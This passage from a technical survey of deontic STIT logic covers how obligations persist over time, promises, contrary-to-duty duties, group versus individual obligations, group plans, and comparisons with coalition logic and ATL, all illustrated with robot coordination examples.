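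In the job example, this makes accepting worth 10. Even the momentary ought of the 2024 logic therefore requires the robot to accept, which the dominance ought does not. The strategic ought adds the duty to finish. Both the momentary and the strategic ought are possibilist, because the ranking assumes that the agent will choose well later. If training has produced a robot that drops jobs, neither ought takes this into account.

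### How obligations pass to the next moment

A designer will want to know whether a duty still holds as time passes. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas studied this for the dominance ought in their 2021 paper on self-driving cars. They first showed that two plausible rules fail. Below, Fφ means that φ is true now or at some later moment of the history.

The simpler rule is ⊙[a]Xφ → X⊙[a]φ. In words, if a ought to ensure that φ is true at the next moment, then at the next moment a ought to ensure φ. Their counterexample is a tree in which the agent takes a suboptimal action. For instance, a robot ought to ensure that a gate is shut at the next moment, but leaves it open. At the next moment, it is settled that the gate is open, so nobody can ensure that it is shut, and nobody has a duty to do so.

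The other rule concerns duties without a date:

⊙[a]Fφ ∧ ¬[a]Fφ ∧ X◇[a]Fφ → X⊙[a]Fφ

If an agent ought to ensure that φ happens eventually but does not do so now, it may no longer have that obligation at the next moment, even if it can still ensure φ then. This is because the best remaining option may not include φ. Suppose a robot can deliver a medicine now, which is worth 10. If it waits, it can then either deliver the medicine late, worth 3, or return it to the pharmacy, worth 6. Delivering now dominates waiting, so the robot ought to ensure that the medicine arrives eventually. If it waits, it ought to return the medicine instead. That seems right for a drug that has expired. For a drug that keeps, the designer would give late delivery a higher value than returning it, and the robot would still be obliged to deliver it.

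Because the agent acts suboptimally in both counterexamples, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas added the assumption that it acts optimally, written a*. They then proved two rules:

- ⊙[a]Xφ ∧ a* → X⊙[a]φ
- ⊙[a]Fφ ∧ a* ∧ □¬φ → X⊙[a]Fφ

Both rules are valid, but the obligations they pass on are empty, because they require the agent to ensure something already settled. Under the rule for Xφ, if agent a ought to ensure Xφ and acts optimally, its action guarantees that φ is true at the next moment on every history in the chosen cell. Because agents cannot choose between undivided histories, every history through the next moment lies in that cell, so φ is settled by then. Agent a then ought to ensure φ only in the sense in which every agent ought to ensure any settled fact, such as the corridor being one robot wide. The published proof omits this argument and goes directly from φ being true on the actual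 history to the obligation. The obligation from the rule for Fφ is empty for the same reason, since an optimal action has already guaranteed that φ will happen, whatever the agent does next.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also give a rule that does not assume optimal action. In their example, someone ought to visit an ill relative today or tomorrow, and doesn't go today. It follows from the rule that the person ought to go tomorrow, but the rule holds only in models that meet a special condition. Roughly, whenever an agent rules out the first alternative and can still ensure the second at the next moment, every optimal action at that moment must ensure the second. For an agent that has acted suboptimally, this condition assumes the conclusion, so the designer has to choose values that make the duty persist.

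Suppose that in the visit example, a visit on either day is worth 10 and no visit is worth 0. Visiting today leads to 10, while waiting leads to 10 or 0, so visiting today dominates waiting. The momentary ought is therefore cautious and requires the person to go today, even though going tomorrow would be just as good. Under the strategic ought, going today and going tomorrow are both optimal plans, so the duty is to go on one of the two days.

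A strategic obligation can also carry over to the next moment with its content unchanged. In the 2024 logic, suppose that an agent strategically ought to ensure Xφ and takes an optimal action. Any strategy that is optimal from the next moment onwards can be combined with that action to form a strategy that was optimal from the start. The combined strategy guarantees Xφ, so the later strategy guarantees φ, and the agent strategically ought to ensure φ at the next moment. This time φ need not be settled, because φ may itself be about the future. After accepting the job, the robot strategically ought to finish it but can still drop it.

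### Promises and deadlines

Many duties leave the agent free to choose when to act. Rong and Ding write an undated promise as FO_a[a]φ, where O_a is their operator for what a ought to ensure. It means that at some later moment a ought to ensure φ. Until then, a owes nothing, and the formula is still true if a fails at that moment. The alternative O_a[a]Fφ puts the duty in the present, but requires an available action that already guarantees φ. At m1 in the job example, no action guarantees finishing, so the robot cannot have this duty. For a fixed date, they suggest repeating X, so that XXXO_a[a]φ expresses a duty due in three steps.

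Lorini (2013), in *Temporal STIT logic and its application to normative reasoning*, defines a promise through the consequences of never keeping it. His language contains a special statement v, "agent i does not fulfil its commitment to agent j". With Gv for "v is true now and at every later moment", i is committed to j to ensure φ when the following holds:

□(¬F[i]φ → Gv) ∧ ¬[i]φ

So i is in breach forever on every history where i never ensures φ, and i is not ensuring φ at present. In Lorini's example, a member of a programme committee agrees to review papers for a conference. She wrongs the programme chair on any history where she never reviews them, and the commitment ends once she does. Such a commitment is an achievement obligation (a duty to do something at some point) that is owed to a particular agent.

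Lorini proves that if i is committed now, then at some later moment i will either ensure φ or still be committed. His informal reading, that a commitment persists until the agent carries it out, is stronger, but it also follows from his definition. Histories that pass through the same later moment agree on everything i has ensured before it, so the first half of the formula stays true as long as i has not kept the promise. Lorini notes that he assumes nobody cancels the commitment, though in practice the chair might give the papers to someone else.

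The definition causes problems once a promise becomes impossible to keep. Suppose the conference is over and the reviewer can no longer review anything. She is then in breach on every history, so Gv is settled. The first half of the formula is now true whatever φ is, so she is committed to the chair to do everything she is not currently doing. For example, she is committed both to apologise and not to apologise. To prevent this, each promise needs its own violation statement, so that one impossible promise does not affect the others, and the definition needs another clause requiring that the breach can still be avoided.

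Promises without deadlines are also hard to monitor, because nobody can establish that the reviewer has broken her promise while she can still do the reviews. Lorini left deadlines to later work but sketched a definition in which i wrongs j if i does not ensure φ before the deadline δ. In a language with "until", this becomes □((¬[i]φ U δ) → Fv). When δ arrives, a monitor can check whether i has ensured φ. If δ never arrives, there is no breach.

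### Duties after a violation

An agent that violates one duty may acquire a new one, which deontic logicians call a contrary-to-duty obligation. A tree of moments can often represent this obligation without a special operator, because the agent's duties after a violation depend on the histories that remain. Suppose a robot ought to deliver a parcel. If it delivers the parcel, it ought to collect a signature, and if it skips the delivery, it ought to notify the customer.

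| At the first moment | At the second moment | Value |
|---|---|---|
| deliver | collect a signature | 10 |
| deliver | leave without one | 7 |
| skip | notify the customer | 4 |
| skip | stay silent | 0 |

The dominance ought gives all three duties. Delivering leads to 10 or 7 and skipping to 4 or 0, so delivering dominates. At the second moment, collecting a signature beats leaving without one, and notifying beats staying silent.

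These duties cannot all be derived if every history is simply good or bad. *A Neutral Temporal Deontic STIT Logic* warned that such two-valued utilities can cause problems once the logic includes time, and van Berkel (2023), in *A Logical Analysis of Normative Reasoning*, holds that they reach their limits with contrary-to-duty obligations. In the parcel example, the duty to collect a signature requires one good and one bad history after delivering, and the duty to notify requires the same after skipping. Neither delivering nor skipping then dominates the other, so the duty to deliver disappears. The strategic ought does not restore it, because delivering with a signature and skipping with a notification are equally good plans.

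A designer who uses more than two values still has to space them carefully. If leaving without a signature were worth 3 instead of 7, delivering could turn out worse than skipping and notifying, so the agent would no longer have a momentary duty to deliver. It would keep the strategic duty, because the best plan would still be to deliver and collect a signature.

Sometimes the violation and the new duty concern the same act. In the gentle murderer case, which Broersen mentions, killing is forbidden, but anyone who kills must do so gently. The second duty can't be derived at a later moment, because by then the killing is over. The conditional ought can express it if the model includes killing gently and killing brutally as separate actions. If not killing is worth 10, killing gently 2 and killing brutally 0, then the agent ought not to kill, and given that it kills, it ought to do so gently.

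## What a group ought to ensure, and what follows for its members

In the original corridor, the outcome is best when exactly one robot gets through, but under the dominance ought, neither robot has a duty to bring this about. In his 2001 book *Agency and Deontic Logic*, Horty applied the same ranking to the joint actions of a group G. A joint action consists of one choice cell for each member of G, and a background state is now a combination of choices by all the agents outside G. The group ought to ensure φ, written ⊙[G]φ, if φ is true on every history in every undominated joint action.

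No agents are outside the pair of robots, so there is only one background state. The four joint actions have the values 0, 10, 10 and 4, and only the two with value 10 are undominated. The pair therefore ought to ensure that exactly one robot gets through.

If both robots go and jam, the pair has breached its obligation. But neither robot has breached a duty of its own, because going was an undominated action for both a and b. The same is true if both wait. A monitor that checks each robot only against its individual duties would detect no breach in either case.

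### Links between a group's duties and its members'

In *The irreducibility of collective obligations*, Tamminga and Hindriks (2019) worked out which links between a group's duties and its members' duties are valid. They consider a single simultaneous choice and rate each outcome as ideal or not ideal. In the corridor example, the value 10 becomes "ideal" and the values 0 and 4 become "not ideal", which leaves the duties unchanged.

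| Principle | Valid? |
|---|---|
| If a group ought to ensure φ, so ought each member | no |
| If a member ought to ensure φ, so ought the group | no |
| A group and one of its subgroups never have contradictory duties | yes |
| Two groups with no common member never have contradictory duties | yes |
| Two groups with a common member never have contradictory duties | no |

The corridor is a counterexample to the first principle. The second fails in the version where it is also worth 10 for both robots to wait, so that a ought to wait. The pair does equally well if a goes and b waits, so it has no duty to ensure that a waits. If a goes and b waits, a breaches its own duty even though the pair fulfils its duty.

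The third principle can be proved by replacing part of a joint action. Suppose a subgroup ought to ensure φ and the whole group ought to ensure ¬φ. Every optimal joint action of the whole group then guarantees ¬φ. The subgroup's part in such an action cannot be optimal for the subgroup, or it would guarantee φ as well. So some optimal action of the subgroup dominates that part. Replacing the part with this action gives a joint action of the whole group that is at least as good as the original, and therefore also optimal. But the new joint action guarantees φ, which contradicts the whole group's obligation to ensure ¬φ.

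Overlapping groups are more troublesome. Tamminga and Hindriks use a model from Kooi and Tamminga's 2008 paper *Moral conflicts between groups of agents*, and illustrate it with three people, different pairs of whom could rescue a swimmer. The same structure arises when robots a and b stand beside separate crates and each can stay or leave. Robot c can go to either crate, and a crate moves only if two robots are there. The only goal is to move one crate.

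Robots a and c can together guarantee success, whatever b does, only if a stays and c goes to a's crate. So they ought to ensure that c goes to a's crate. By the same reasoning, b and c ought to ensure that c goes to b's crate. Robot c cannot do both. As a group, the three robots ought to ensure that a crate moves, but they have no duty about where c goes. A designer who derives duties separately for each group can therefore give a shared robot contradictory instructions, even though every group has the same goal.

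### Conventions, roles and the order of moves

In the corridor example, a designer can close the gap between the group's obligation and the robots' individual obligations by adding a convention, such as "the eastbound robot goes first". If robot a is eastbound, then a ought to go and b ought to wait, and when both comply, exactly one gets through. As with the cyclists, the modeller has to write the convention into the values, which then measure compliance with the convention rather than harm.

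Roles can leave one agent without a substantive duty. In the earlier version where a's delivery is urgent, b ought to wait, but a still has no such duty. If both wait, the pair again fails without either agent breaching a duty. The designer can add a conditional duty for a, since a ought to go given that b waits.

The duties change if the robots move in turn, with a choosing first and b seeing the result. Then b ought to wait if a has gone and go if a has waited, so any failure breaches a duty of b's. But the pair no longer has a momentary duty at the first moment, because no choice available then guarantees what b will do later. Only a strategic ought for the pair could require, from the start, that exactly one robot get through.

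An announcement alone does not change the ranking. If a sends "I will go" but can still wait, both of a's actions remain in the model and b's duties stay the same. For the message to affect those duties, the model needs a way to represent an agreement.

### Group plans

*Collective obligations, group plans and individual actions* (Tamminga and Duijf, 2017) studies groups whose members design a plan together and then publicly adopt it. In Tamminga and Hindriks's version, a group plan is a set of one or more of the group's optimal joint actions, and each member has a member obligation to do its part in one of those actions.

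Suppose the robots adopt the plan that a goes and b waits. If they jam, b has breached its member obligation by going. If both wait, a has breached its own by waiting. Every failure of the pair now involves a breach by at least one member.

A plan has this property only if it is closed, meaning that every combination of the parts it allows the members is also in the plan. Consider the plan "either a goes and b waits, or b goes and a waits". It contains only optimal joint actions, but if a does its part in the first and b does its part in the second, both go and they jam, even though each has followed the plan. The corridor has only two closed plans, each with a single joint action. In the version where it is worth 10 for both to wait, "b waits and a does as it likes" is also closed. A program can test whether a plan is closed by checking every combination of the parts it allows.

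Member obligations are not a kind of individual obligation. Suppose the plan is that robot a goes and b waits. If a waits, it breaches its member obligation but no individual one. In the version where a is individually obliged to wait, the same plan still requires a to go, so a must breach one duty to fulfil the other. Tamminga and Hindriks allow that either duty may outweigh the other. A designer can avoid this conflict by using the conditional ought, because going and waiting are equally good for a given that b waits. Using it is reasonable only if a can rely on b to wait.

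The group can also succeed without its members following the plan. If a waits and b goes, exactly one robot gets through, although both have done the opposite of what they agreed. A monitor should therefore check separately whether the group fulfilled its obligation and whether each member followed the plan. After a failure, it should also check whether the plan was closed. If it was, the group would have succeeded had every member complied. If it was not, the plan's designers may be at fault, though dividing responsibility requires more than this logic.

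The account assumes that the plan is common knowledge and that adopting it creates a duty to contribute. It does not derive that duty from the dominance ranking, and it does not include a duty for the robots to adopt a plan. Tamminga and Hindriks mention Virginia Held's argument that even a random collection of people can be morally responsible for failing to decide how to act, which could support such a duty.

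### Can statements about individuals replace statements about groups?

A designer might hope to do without group operators by writing a longer formula about individual agents. Tamminga, Duijf and Van De Putte (2021), in *Expressivity Results for Deontic Logics of Collective Agency*, determined when this is possible. Their models are the same one-shot games with ideal and non-ideal outcomes, and their full language adds three kinds of expression to ordinary propositional logic with □:

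- OK_G: group G is performing an admissible action, that is, an undominated one.
- [G]φ: group G ensures φ.
- ⊙[G]φ: group G ought to ensure φ.

A language may include each of the three kinds for all groups, for single agents only, or not at all, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 languages. Two formulas are equivalent if they have the same truth value at every outcome of every model. One language is at least as expressive as another if every formula of the second has an equivalent in the first.

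Some of the 27 turn out to be equally expressive, because admissibility can define obligation:

⊙[G]φ ↔ □(OK_G → φ)

A group ought to ensure φ exactly when φ is true at every outcome in which the group acts admissibly. Obligation operators therefore add no expressive power to a language that has OK_G for every group, and individual obligation operators add none to a language that has OK_a for single agents. This reduces the 27 languages to 18 distinct levels of expressive power.

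Tamminga and colleagues use bisimulations to separate the levels. A bisimulation links the outcomes of one model to those of another so that linked outcomes agree on all elementary statements and every outcome has a partner. Each kind of expression adds a condition. For [a]φ, for example, if two outcomes are linked, every outcome that a's action allows at the first must have a partner that a's action allows at the second. They prove, for each of the 27 languages, that two outcomes satisfy the same formulas exactly when a suitable bisimulation links them. So a statement true at one of two linked outcomes and false at the other has no equivalent in that language.

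In one of their pairs of models, the first fits the corridor and the second fits a task in which two robots must either both lift a beam or both leave it alone. Let D be the statement that the robots act differently. In the corridor, the ideal outcomes are those where D is true, so the two robots as a group ought to ensure D. In the beam task, the group ought to ensure ¬D. Linking the outcomes that agree on D matches the two models. In both, neither robot alone can ensure D or ¬D, the group can ensure either, and all individual actions are admissible. The same statements about what individuals ought to do, and about what individuals and groups ensure, therefore hold in both models. A designer cannot use these statements to determine whether the group ought to coordinate on different actions or on the same one.

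Their counterexample for agency needs three agents and is a majority vote. Suppose three robots vote on opening a door, and two votes in favour are enough. No single robot can ensure that the door opens or that it stays shut, but any two can ensure that it opens by voting in favour. In a second model, the third robot has only one action, and the door opens if the other two vote alike. Again, no single robot can ensure either result. But unlike in the first model, the first and third robots together cannot ensure that the door opens, because the result still depends on the second robot's vote. If every outcome in both models is ideal, statements about individual agency and group admissibility cannot distinguish the two models.

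| Statement about a group | Vocabulary that cannot express it |
|---|---|
| what the group ensures | what individuals ensure; which individuals and groups act admissibly; what individuals and groups ought to ensure |
| what the group ought to ensure | what individuals and groups ensure; which individuals act admissibly; what individuals ought to ensure |
| whether the group acts admissibly | what individuals and groups ensure; which individuals act admissibly; what individuals and groups ought to ensure |

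So none of the three collective notions reduces to individual ones. Group obligation reduces to group admissibility, but not the other way round, which matters for detecting breaches. If the pair ought to ensure φ and φ is false, the pair has acted inadmissibly. But if no statement in the vocabulary separates good outcomes from bad ones, the pair can act inadmissibly and no formula about obligations will show it. A designer should either include OK_G or make sure that the elementary statements describe every outcome that matters.

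As an exception, individual STIT can express the agency of a group when only two agents exist. In these models, the pair's joint action fixes the outcome, so "the pair ensures φ" is equivalent to φ. The exception does not cover the pair's obligations, as the corridor and beam examples show, or STIT models in which chance leaves several histories open after both robots have chosen.

Tamminga and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the view that facts about groups reduce to facts about individuals. A critic could propose different models or truth conditions and prove a reduction for those. But for a designer who accepts Horty's ranking, a complete list of what each robot can do and ought to do may still not determine the team's obligations.

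### Groups with different interests

All of these results assume one set of values for everybody. Kooi and Tamminga dropped that assumption in *Conflicting Obligations in Multi-agent Deontic Logic* (2006), where the basic statement is "group G ought to see to it that φ in the interest of group F". G and F may be different groups. The ranking of G's actions works as before but uses F's values.

Kooi and Tamminga applied their logic to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose robots a and b belong to rival firms, and each can either share a loading bay or block it. *Conditional Ought, a Game Theoretical Perspective* uses the payoffs below, with a's listed first, for the same dilemma.

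| | b shares | b blocks |
|---|---|---|
| **a shares** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **a blocks** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the pair's interest is the sum of the two payoffs, the duties are:

| In the interest of | a ought to | b ought to | The pair ought to ensure that |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | block | share | a blocks and b shares |
| b | share | block | a shares and b blocks |
| the pair | share | share | both share |

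Within each row, the duties of the robots and the pair are compatible, as the principle about groups and subgroups requires. Conflicts appear between rows. Robot a ought to block in its own interest, while the pair ought, in the pair's interest, to ensure that a shares. The 2006 paper proves a theorem that characterizes conflicting obligations, and Kooi and Tamminga's 2008 paper covers moral conflicts between groups.

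Labelling each duty with an interest keeps the formulas consistent, but somebody still has to decide which duties a robot should obey. If a firm programs its robot to obey only the duties in the firm's own interest, and its rival does the same, both robots will block the bay. A contract or regulator could make the duties in the pair's interest binding instead. That would give each robot a definite action in this example, but not in the corridor, where the robots already share an interest and lack only coordination.

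Tamminga (2010), in *Nash Equilibria in Multi-agent Deontic Logic*, connected this language to strategic games by adding conditional duties and permissions. An outcome is a Nash equilibrium if no agent would gain by changing only its own action. In deontic terms, each agent is permitted, in its own interest, to do what it does given what the others do. Both robots blocking the bay is an equilibrium, although it has the lowest total payoff. The corridor has two equilibria, one for each robot getting through, so these permissions do not determine which robot should go. They describe outcomes that are stable once reached, whereas a group plan selects one in advance.

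### Is every set of agents a group?

So far, any set of agents has counted as a group, even robots that have never exchanged a message. Tamminga and Hindriks take this broad usage from Held, who argued that five strangers in a subway car could be collectively responsible for standing by during a strangling. Khaitovich (2023), in *Plan-restricted group STIT logic*, reports the common objection that agents form a group only if they share attitudes such as beliefs, desires or intentions.

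The objection does not matter when the agents' actions do not interact. Suppose robot a is in Lisbon, robot z is in Oslo, and the value of a history is the sum of one part that depends only on a and another that depends only on z. A joint action is then optimal exactly when each robot's own action is optimal, so the pair's obligation adds nothing to its members' individual obligations.

The problem is more serious when the actions do interact but the agents cannot coordinate. If two robots approach the corridor from around blind corners, without a radio or a right-of-way rule, the group ought still requires them to ensure that exactly one gets through. "Ought implies can" is satisfied, since some joint action guarantees this result, but neither robot can know its part. As with the hidden coin, the obligation is objective. The designer, who could have installed a radio, can use it as a standard,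 but the robots cannot use it to decide what to do.

Blomberg and Petersson would deny that such robots share an obligation. In *Team reasoning and collective moral obligation*, they argue that agents share a moral obligation only if each can view the situation from the group's perspective and has at least a general capacity to deliberate about what they ought to do together. For robots, this suggests testing whether each controller represents the joint options and can select among them. Blomberg and Petersson also hold that a shared obligation does not imply individual obligations to contribute, so a designer who adopts their account still needs a plan or convention to assign each robot its part.

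Standard group STIT also has a difficulty with agency, because if a group ensures φ, so does every larger set that contains it. When b waits, b ensures that there is no jam, and so does the set consisting of b and the robot in Oslo. Belnap, Perloff and Xu therefore distinguished a stricter notion, in which each member's contribution must be essential. This excludes the robot in Oslo, but Troquard observes that it goes to the opposite extreme, because if a group has brought about a result, no larger group that contains it can share in bringing it about.

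**Active groups.** Khaitovich treats a set of agents as an active group only where they have a joint intention and their actions do not contradict it. Suppose the robots intend that a goes and b waits. The pair is then active on h2 and inactive on the other three histories. This lets a modeller state that agents can act as a group but do not. It also addresses the undecidability of full group STIT with three or more agents.

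When a group G is inactive, [G]φ is true for every φ, even a contradiction. The formula "the pair ensures that there is no jam" is therefore true on h1, where the robots jam, so a specification has to add that the group is active. One of the published axioms, [G₁ ∩ G₂]φ ↔ [G₁][G₂]φ, needs the same qualification. If G₁ is an inactive pair, G₂ is one of its members and φ is a contradiction, the right side is true but the left side is false. Obligations, which Khaitovich's logic does not include, raise another difficulty. The pair stops being a group exactly when it departs from its plan, so a group duty has to be based on the fact that the pair could have acted as a group.

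**Groups held together by assistance.** Troquard (2025), in *A Simple Logic of Cohesive Group Agency*, instead looks at how members help one another. The basic expressions are Eᵢφ, "i brings about φ", and Aᵢφ, "i tries to bring about φ". Agent i successfully assists j in achieving φ when j tries to achieve it and i brings it about that, if j tries, φ is true:

Eᵢ(Aⱼφ → φ) ∧ Aⱼφ

A cohesion network is a graph of who has to assist whom. Its arrows run between subgroups, and it must involve every member of the group. The group brings about φ if all the assistance in at least one permitted network is given. In Troquard's example of three people lifting a piano, the network has an arrow from each person to the other two. They lift it together if each tries and each brings it about that, if the other two try, the piano rises.

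In the corridor example, this distinguishes cooperation from luck. Suppose a goes and b waits only because its battery is flat. Exactly one robot gets through, but if neither was trying to achieve that result, the pair did not bring it about cohesively. Adding the robot in Oslo to the set does not in itself make it part of the group. However, a designer must specify the permitted networks and decide what counts as "trying" for a machine. Troquard treats trying as a judgement made by an outside observer, which avoids attributing intentions to robots but leaves open what criterion the observer should use. The resulting logic is decidable for every choice of networks, but it is not a STIT logic and has no operator for obligation. It could therefore be used to identify the groups that act together, but not what they ought to do.

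**Groups formed by joint commitments.** *A Dynamic Deontic Simplicial Logic for Joint Commitments* (Cignarale and Rincon Galeana, 2026) represents agreements geometrically. A point stands for one agent's commitments, a line for a joint commitment of two agents, and a filled triangle for a joint commitment of three. In the paper's example, Alex invites Baldo and Carla to a party, and Baldo accepts. If Carla declines in the group chat, the model is a filled triangle in which she is committed to staying away. If she does not reply, the model is only the line between Alex and Baldo. If all three agree to come, but only in separate conversations between pairs, the model has three lines and no filled triangle.

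These distinctions are useful for software agents that make agreements by exchanging messages. A robot that refuses to give way differs from one that has not answered, and three agreements between pairs of robots do not amount to a plan for all three. The dynamic part of the logic represents new commitments by retaining the configurations compatible with them. Agents must restate any existing commitments they want to keep.

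The operator for joint commitment, D_Gφ, adds less to the logic than the geometry does. D_Gφ is true in a configuration if every member of G is present and φ is true in all configurations that contain the same points for those members. But a group can commit itself only to statements about its own members, and Cignarale and Rincon Galeana prove that the truth of such statements cannot vary between those configurations. D_Gφ is therefore true exactly when all the members are present and φ is true, so a joint commitment is always fulfilled within a configuration. They explain this as an assumption that agents are faithful, and they leave unfaithful agents to future work. As a result, the logic can express that two robots agreed to take turns, but it needs another operator to express that they ought to have done so when they jam.

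## Comparison with logics of games and strategies

Most computer scientists who verify multi-agent systems use logics of games instead of STIT. A typical formula in these logics is true when a given coalition can force a given result, whatever the other agents do. Logicians have compared the two traditions by translating formulas from one into the other.

### Can the coalition force the result?

Coalition logic, which Marc Pauly introduced in 2001, describes what coalitions of agents can ensure in a single step. *A Logic of Inability* (Wang, 2026) restates its central definition, under which a coalition can ensure φ if it has a joint action that makes φ true at the next state, whatever the other agents do. In the original corridor, for example, the pair can ensure that exactly one robot gets through, but neither robot can ensure this alone.

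Wang studies what coalitions cannot ensure. If a coalition cannot ensure a result, no smaller coalition within it can either. To show that no group drawn from three robots can guarantee switching off a monitor, an engineer only has to test all three together. Testing each robot alone is not enough, as the corridor pair shows. Inability is a weak safety guarantee, because robots that cannot ensure that the monitor goes off may still switch it off if a technician leaves a door open. The result is impossible only if the coalition of all agents, including the technician, cannot ensure it.

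Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman published in 2002, describes what a coalition can guarantee by following a strategy. The formula ⟨⟨J⟩⟩Xφ means that coalition J has a strategy that guarantees φ at the next state, and ⟨⟨J⟩⟩Gφ means that J has a strategy that guarantees φ from now on. In the job offer example, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F finished is true before the robot accepts, because the robot can plan to accept the job and then finish it.

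Strategy logic gives strategies names. The formula ∃x∀y(a,x)(b,y)X¬jam means that there is a strategy x such that, for every strategy y, there is no jam in the next state if a follows x and b follows y. Because strategies have names, a formula can change one agent's strategy and keep the other agents' strategies the same. *Exact Complexity of the Satisfiability Problem for Strategy Logic* (2026) uses this in a proof to express that one agent's action makes no difference to the next state.

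### Splitting ability in two

Broersen, Herzig and Troquard (2009), in *What groups do, can do, and know they can do*, translate coalition logic into a group STIT logic. Their main clause, in ATL's notation, is:

⟨⟨J⟩⟩Xφ becomes ◇[J]Xφ

In words, "J can ensure φ next" becomes "possibly, J sees to it that φ holds next". ◇ selects a history and, with it, one of J's choice cells. [J] requires Xφ to hold on every history in that cell. Together they mean that J has a joint action that guarantees φ next, whatever the others do.

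Broersen and colleagues prove that a formula is a theorem of coalition logic exactly when its translation is a theorem of their STIT logic with two added assumptions: time has no end, and the choices of all the agents together fix the outcome. The translation needs the operator X because, in coalition logic, a door can consistently be open at the next state and shut at the one after. Without X, the translated formula would describe the door as open and shut at the same moment.

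The split explains why, in coalition logic, "a can ensure ψ" does not follow from "a can ensure φ" and "a can ensure that φ implies ψ". For example, robot a can go, which ensures that it enters. It can also wait, which ensures that if it enters, it gets through, because it does not enter. But it cannot ensure that it gets through. In STIT, a single choice that guarantees both φ and that φ implies ψ also guarantees ψ. The inference fails only when ◇ lets the two guarantees come from different choices.

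The translation does not extend to longer plans if it uses only the ordinary cstit operator. When the robot receives the job offer, ◇[a]F finished is false, because accepting the job leaves the robot free to drop it later. The corresponding ATL formula is true, so its translation needs a strategic operator.

Broersen translates ATL into CTL.STIT. ⟨⟨J⟩⟩Gφ becomes "possibly, J strategically sees to it that φ always holds", and the clauses for "next" and "until" follow the same pattern. "Possibly" is the operator ◇, which selects a new strategy for every agent, while the strategic operator keeps J's strategies fixed and varies everyone else's. Broersen lists the translated axioms of ATL as valid in CTL.STIT and sketches the other half of the proof, that the translation also preserves satisfiability.

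### What agents can do and what they are doing

A game structure for the corridor might have only two possible next states, "jam" and "clear". We can then compare the case where a goes and b waits with the case where a waits and b goes.

| | a goes, b waits | a waits, b goes |
|---|---|---|
| ATL: a can ensure no jam | true | true |
| ATL: b can ensure no jam | true | true |
| STIT: a ensures no jam | false | true |
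| STIT: b ensures no jam | true | false |

No ATL formula distinguishes the two cases, because ATL evaluates formulas at states and both cases pass from the same state to "clear". The difference matters for monitoring because, if b has a duty to ensure that there is no jam, b fulfils it in the left-hand case and breaches it in the right-hand one, although the corridor stays clear in both.

A modeller can avoid this problem by storing each robot's last action in the next state. Grossi, Lorini and Schwarzentruber (2015) apply this idea in *The Ceteris Paribus Structure of Logics of Game Forms*. They translate group STIT without time, for agents with a bounded number of choices, into a logic whose operators refer only to agreement on elementary statements. Once those statements record the actions, "J ensures φ" means that φ is true at every state that agrees with the present one on the actions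 of group J.

Coalition logic also leaves out some facts about which choices are available. Suppose robot a controls a door and can open or shut it. Add a third action, which leaves the decision to b. Robot a can still ensure either result, b still can't ensure either, and every formula of coalition logic keeps its truth value, but a no longer has to decide. *Inquisitive Action Logic* (Ciardelli 2026) develops a logic for such cases, in which an agent determines the answer to a question if the answer was open and each of the agent's actions settles it. For a yes-or-no question, STIT can express this as □([a]Xopen ∨ [a]X¬open), together with the condition that the answer was not already settled. The formula is true with two actions and false with three. A designer who wants a to be answerable for the door should therefore check whether a can leave the decision to another agent, as well as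 whether a can open and shut the door.

Another reason Broersen gives for wanting to express what agents are doing is that engineers often verify one component on the assumption that another behaves correctly. In his example, if agent 1 keeps a communication channel running, agents 2 and 3 can reach an agreement. He suggests writing this as an ordinary conditional, with what agent 1 ensures as the antecedent and what agents 2 and 3 can ensure as the consequent.

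The corridor reveals a problem with this suggestion. If b waits, a can get through. But the conditional "if b ensures that it stays out, then ◇[a]X(a gets through)" is false when b waits. The ◇ reopens b's choice, so a would have to be able to get through whatever b does. To keep b's choice fixed, the designer can write:

¬[b]¬X(a gets through)

This means that b's present choice leaves open the possibility that a gets through. The formula is true when b waits and false when b goes. If chance could also affect the result, the formula would need [{a,b}] before the X, so that a and b together guarantee the result. Both versions require agency operators that are separate from the temporal operators. CTL.STIT combines the two kinds of operator, partly because separating them would make the logic undecidable for three or more agents.

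Splitting ability into two operators also allows a knowledge operator, K, to be placed between them. In an example from Broersen and colleagues, Ann is blind and cannot tell whether the light is on. If the room has a button that always leaves the light on, she can knowingly ensure that it will be on, written ◇K[Ann]Xon. If it has a switch that toggles the light, she knows only that one of her actions would leave it on, written K◇[Ann]Xon. Adding a knowledge operator to ATL gives K⟨⟨Ann⟩⟩Xon, which is true in both rooms.

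Some versions of ATL instead require the available actions to have the same names in states that Ann cannot tell apart. Broersen and colleagues object that renaming "toggle" as "put the light on" in one state and "put the light off" in the other would then give Ann knowledge she does not have. This objection has less force for a robot with a fixed set of commands, since the designer has no reason to rename a command from state to state.

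### Equilibrium and dominance

Defining a Nash equilibrium also requires holding the other agents' choices fixed. Group STIT can do this for each agent i with the operator for everyone except i. The agents' present choices form an equilibrium if no agent i does better on any history where the others make the same choices. To express this condition, the language also needs statements about each agent's payoff.

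In Johan van Benthem's matrix game logic, the states are the boxes of a payoff table. Each agent i has one operator that ranges over the boxes where i's action is the same as in the current box, and a "freedom" operator that ranges over the boxes where everyone else's actions are the same. These translate directly into group STIT. The first becomes [i], and the second becomes the stit operator for all agents except i. With two agents, the freedom operator of one is the stit operator of the other, so the translation needs no operators for larger groups. It covers choices and freedom but not the preference operator that van Benthem's full logic adds.

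Equilibrium and the dominance ought can give different results, as the two versions of the corridor with shared values show.

| | Original corridor: breaches a duty? | Original corridor: equilibrium? | Both waiting worth 10: breaches a duty? | Both waiting worth 10: equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both go | no | no | yes | no |
| only a goes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| only b goes | no | yes | yes | yes |
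| both wait | no | no | no | yes |

In the original corridor, a jam breaches no individual duty but is not an equilibrium. If the outcome where both robots wait is worth 10, it is an equilibrium for a to go while b waits, because a would gain nothing by waiting too. But a still breaches its duty to wait. Dominance protects against the possibility that b goes, whereas equilibrium takes b's waiting as given. A designer who is unsure how the other robot will behave therefore has reason to prefer dominance, while one who wants to predict where a system of self-interested agents might settle needs equilibrium.

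Game logics usually give each agent its own goal, and named strategies let a formula compare one plan with another. *A Hyperlogic for Strategies in Stochastic Games (Extended Version)* (2025) gives an example in which two agents have different goals and chance affects the result. A formula states that the agents have a joint strategy from which neither can increase its probability of success by deviating alone. Evaluating the formula involves combining the Markov chains that the original and altered strategies produce and comparing the probabilities. ATL cannot express this comparison because it has neither names for strategies nor numerical probabilities.

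### Trees and graphs of states

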